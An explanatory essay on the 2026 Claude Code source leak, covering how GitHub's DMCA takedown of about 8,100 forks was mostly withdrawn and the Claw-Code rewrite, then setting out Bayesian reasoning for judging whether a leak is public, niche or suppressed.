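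A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, spotted the file. A post on X linking to the code drew more than 30 million views, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026), and within hours people had put copies on GitHub. Late that day, Anthropic sent GitHub a DMCA notice about a repository containing the leaked code. The notice also listed nearly 100 forks of that repository, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

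GitHub took down far more than that. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* quotes GitHub's note on the takedown, which refers to an "entire network of 8.1K repositories". GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that GitHub normally removes only the forks that a notice identifies and splits up the network to spare the others. But GitHub's records show that it can act against a whole network when the network has more than 100 repositories and the sender alleges that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original. The 2026 notice probably triggered that exception.

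The network was so large because it included Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, where the company had deliberately published some material. Thousands of developers who had forked that repository lost their forks, although many had never shared leaked code. A spokesperson quoted by Analytics Insight said the takedown "reached more repositories than intended". Within hours, Anthropic withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest.

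Only 97 repositories stayed down, so the widely repeated figure of more than 8,000 removed copies is about 80 times too high. On 1 April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported thousands of removed copies, and the summary in GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code* has "more than 8,000 copies and adaptations". *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026) still gave the figure of 8,000 copies two weeks later, despite the correction. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) describes the correction, but its title gives 8,100 as the number of notices rather than repositories. That would be about three times as many notices as GitHub processed in all of 2025.

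Some accounts gave much larger numbers. Root.cz's *Anthropic omylem zveřejnil zdrojové kódy Claude Code, probíhá přepis do jiných jazyků* reported that people had copied a repository with the leaked code more than 41,500 times, and the blog Live in the Future reported 82,000 forks. Neither number can be right for the repository that Anthropic named, because its entire network contained only about 8,100 repositories. They might refer to a repository outside that network. The lower figure of 97 leaves out any copies that people uploaded as separate projects, posted on other sites or kept on their own computers.

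### The version that stayed up

Before GitHub had processed the notice, a developer named Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex, another AI programming tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in a different programming language and published the result on GitHub as Claw-Code. According to Freire, it gained 100,000 stars in a day, faster than any repository before it. A star bookmarks a repository without copying it. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reported instead that people had forked, or copied, Claw-Code almost 100,000 times.

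Claw-Code was still online on 30 April, when Jenkins wrote about it. Jenkins thinks it probably counts as a derivative work under copyright law, but no court had ruled on that. Its page had a disclaimer that the repository was "now centred on Python source" instead of the leaked code. The word "now" suggests that the repository may once have held the leaked code, in which case some early forks could still contain it.

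The rewrite makes it harder to decide what counts as a copy. Someone searching for an exact line from the leaked files wouldn't find it in Claw-Code, but a competitor could still learn a lot from it about how Claude Code works. Removing every original file would therefore limit access to the text much more than access to the ideas.

### An earlier leak with more removals

This was the second time in just over a year that Claude Code's source had leaked. In March 2025, a few weeks after the tool's release, Anthropic complained to GitHub about a repository and a long list of its forks, and GitHub removed the whole network of 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025). In another notice, Anthropic objected to a tool that a developer had built from code extracted from the official package, and GitHub removed 15 more repositories (GitHub, 2025).

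The 2025 leak therefore led to 453 lasting removals and the 2026 leak to 97, although the 2026 leak was far more famous. An assistant that used lasting removals to compare the two would rank them in the wrong order. Much of the difference may come from how GitHub processed the notices, because in 2025 the whole network stayed down.

### The same leak on three dates

The signals about the 2026 leak changed a lot over eight months.

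| Signal | 31 March 2026 | 30 April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Nothing, or memories of the 2025 leak | Much the same | Depends on the model's cutoff |
| Search | Copies of the original code on GitHub | Claw-Code online, 97 repositories gone, other copies uncounted | Needs a new check of each address |
| News | Reports of the leak and of what the code contained | Many reports, some with the figure of 8,000 copies | The same reports, plus later analyses |
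| Removal records | None until GitHub processed the notice | A notice and its partial withdrawal | The same |

On day one, every signal except the model's recall suggested a public leak. Axios, citing an Anthropic spokesperson, described unreleased features in the leaked code, and Nolan (2026) covered the leak for *Fortune* that afternoon in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. Recall could have misled an assistant, though. Models in use that day had finished training before the leak, but some might have learned about the 2025 leak of the same product's source code. Such a model could have confused the two and told a user that this was old news and that GitHub had removed the copies a year earlier.

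After a month, an assistant that relied on the headlines would probably have concluded that the leak had been suppressed. One that also read about the withdrawal would have known that most of the 8,100 removals were unrelated to the leaked code. It still couldn't have counted the remaining copies of the original, but it could have checked that Claw-Code was still available.

By December, recall varies between models. GPT-5.6 Sol has a declared cutoff in February 2026, so it can't have learned about the leak in training. Claude Haiku 5.5's coverage of financial news was already thin by April, so it may recall only fragments of one of the best-known leaks of the year and could misclassify it as niche.

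The later coverage is useful evidence about what the leak contained. Sina's *Claude Code 源码泄露* (2026), a blogger's analysis that a news site republished in June, opens by claiming that the blogger read all 512,000 leaked lines. If so, the blogger had a copy at some point after the leak, but that doesn't establish that anyone could still get one in June, let alone in December.

### When does suppression attract attention?

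Trying to suppress something can make it famous, which journalists now call the Streisand effect. In 2003, the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer over an aerial picture of her house, which he had put online as part of a survey of the Californian coast. People had downloaded the picture only six times before the lawsuit, and two of those downloads were by her lawyers. More than 420,000 people visited the site over the following month.

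Most evidence beyond such anecdotes comes from state censorship. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found in 2018 that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, millions of users there installed software to get around the block. Many then joined other blocked sites, such as Twitter and Facebook, and began to read about politics there. But when the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, access alone didn't lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information. Temporary encouragement to read foreign news did have a lasting effect.

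The two results are consistent if censorship attracts readers mainly when people already want the material and notice that it is gone. Instagram's users did both, while most of the students did neither. The photograph also stayed online while the lawsuit was in the news, so curious people could see it immediately. A leak whose last copy disappears before the news covers it might become just as famous without gaining many readers.

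The famous examples also make suppression seem to backfire more often than it does. If a lawyer's email gets a leaked file removed from a forum before anyone writes about it, nobody outside the forum hears of it, so the case never becomes a famous example. An assistant shouldn't assume from cases like Streisand's that a removal notice made a leak more widely known.

The Claude Code leak is also a weak example of a backfire, because people had copied the code across GitHub, and Axios and *Fortune* had reported on it, before Anthropic sent its notice late that day. However, the mistaken removal of thousands of forks then brought more coverage, and fear of legal action seems to have caused the rewrite, which has been harder to remove. Jenkins describes developers rallying overnight because they expected Anthropic to respond.

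### Which leaks look alike?

The three kinds of leak would typically produce the following signals.

| Signal | Public | Niche | Suppressed | Pairs that look alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, for a leak well before the cutoff | Knows the event and perhaps the content | Little or nothing | Anything from nothing to a full account | Public and suppressed if the crawl came before the removals; niche and suppressed if it came after |
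| Search for copies | Live copies from ordinary searches | None, or one that takes skill to find | Dead links and few live copies | Niche and suppressed |
| General news coverage | Usually plenty | Usually none | Often plenty | Public and suppressed; niche and suppressed if a court has barred reporting |
| Removal records | Often some, with other copies still online | Usually none | Some, if the host or search engine publishes them | Public and suppressed; niche and suppressed if nobody publishes them |

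A suppressed leak can look like a niche one on every signal in the table, and like a public one on every signal except the search for copies. Comparing the lists from two search engines doesn't help when both lists are empty. The model's self-report adds little, because models are poor at ranking things that appear rarely in their training text.

Combining signals works better than relying on one. News coverage makes a niche leak unlikely, and the absence of live copies makes a public one unlikely, so an assistant that finds coverage but no copies can reasonably suspect suppression. A removal notice that names the leaked file makes the case much stronger. But if a leak has no coverage, copies or removal records, the assistant can't tell whether it is niche or somebody suppressed it early and quietly.

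### Combining two signals

Bayes' rule shows how far two signals can shift an estimate. The assistant starts with a prior probability for each kind of leak. It multiplies each prior by the chance of seeing each signal in that kind of leak, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to 100%. The numbers below are invented.

| | Public | Niche | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
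| Chance of general news coverage | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Chance of finding no live copy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Product of the three | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.112 |
| Result (product divided by 0.160) | 11% | 19% | 70% |

The news coverage alone would make a public leak most likely, at 47%, and the empty search alone would make a niche leak most likely, at about 63%. Suppression is the most likely explanation only when both signals are present.

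The result depends heavily on the priors, which nobody appears to have measured. If 90% of leaks were niche and the rest were split equally between public and suppressed, the same two signals would imply a 58% probability that the leak is niche and only a 36% probability that it is suppressed. The priors should also reflect how the question arose, because the leaks that users ask about are probably better known than the average leak.

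### Why 70% is too confident

Multiplying the chances assumes that the signals are independent within each kind of leak. Niche leaks with news coverage, for example, would have to be as likely to have surviving copies as niche leaks without it. This assumption is rarely true. When a reporter calls a small forum about a leak, the members may get scared and delete their copies. Suppose that the chance of finding no live copy of a niche leak rises from 50% to 90% once the general press has covered it. The probability of suppression then falls from 70% to 61%, and the probability of a niche leak rises from 19% to 29%.

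The error gets worse when an assistant adds more signals of the same kind. Suppose it also remembers the leak, but only because its training text included the same news coverage. It then runs another search of the same index, which also finds nothing. If it treats both as new evidence with the same chances as before, it multiplies by the news row twice and the search row twice. The probability of suppression rises from 70% to 95%, although the assistant has learned nothing new.

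A removal record, such as a notice in GitHub's archive, can also be partly redundant if the assistant has already counted a news article about the same notice. Otherwise, it could count separately. The assistant should group signals by where they came from before multiplying anything. Its own recall, news articles and pages that repeat those articles might form one group, and searches of the same index another.

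### How many people read a suppressed leak?

Even if the assistant were certain that a leak had been suppressed, it wouldn't know how many people had read the leak before the copies disappeared. If Tarn's lawyers had got the memo off the forum on day one, about 60 people would have read it. They acted after the second month, when it had 30,000 readers. If the newspaper had covered the leak either way, an assistant searching in month twelve could find the same article and the same dead links.

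A leak can also be both niche and suppressed, because "niche" describes only how few people have seen the content. The Afghan dataset may have been both. It was under a superinjunction for almost two years, and Paul Rimmer concluded that the file might not have spread far. The worked example treats the three classes as mutually exclusive to keep the arithmetic simple, so its 19% for niche covers only small leaks that nobody suppressed.

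The time between the leak and the removal is probably the best clue to how many people a leak reached. If the assistant knows when the leak began and the host acted promptly, it can use the date of a removal notice to estimate the longest time the named copies could have been online. But an hour on a popular site can bring more readers than a year on an obscure one. Anthropic sent its notice on the day Claude Code leaked, and by then copies had spread across GitHub. A post linking to the code got more than 30 million views, and 97 repositories stayed down, but neither figure measures how many people read the code or downloaded it before the removals.
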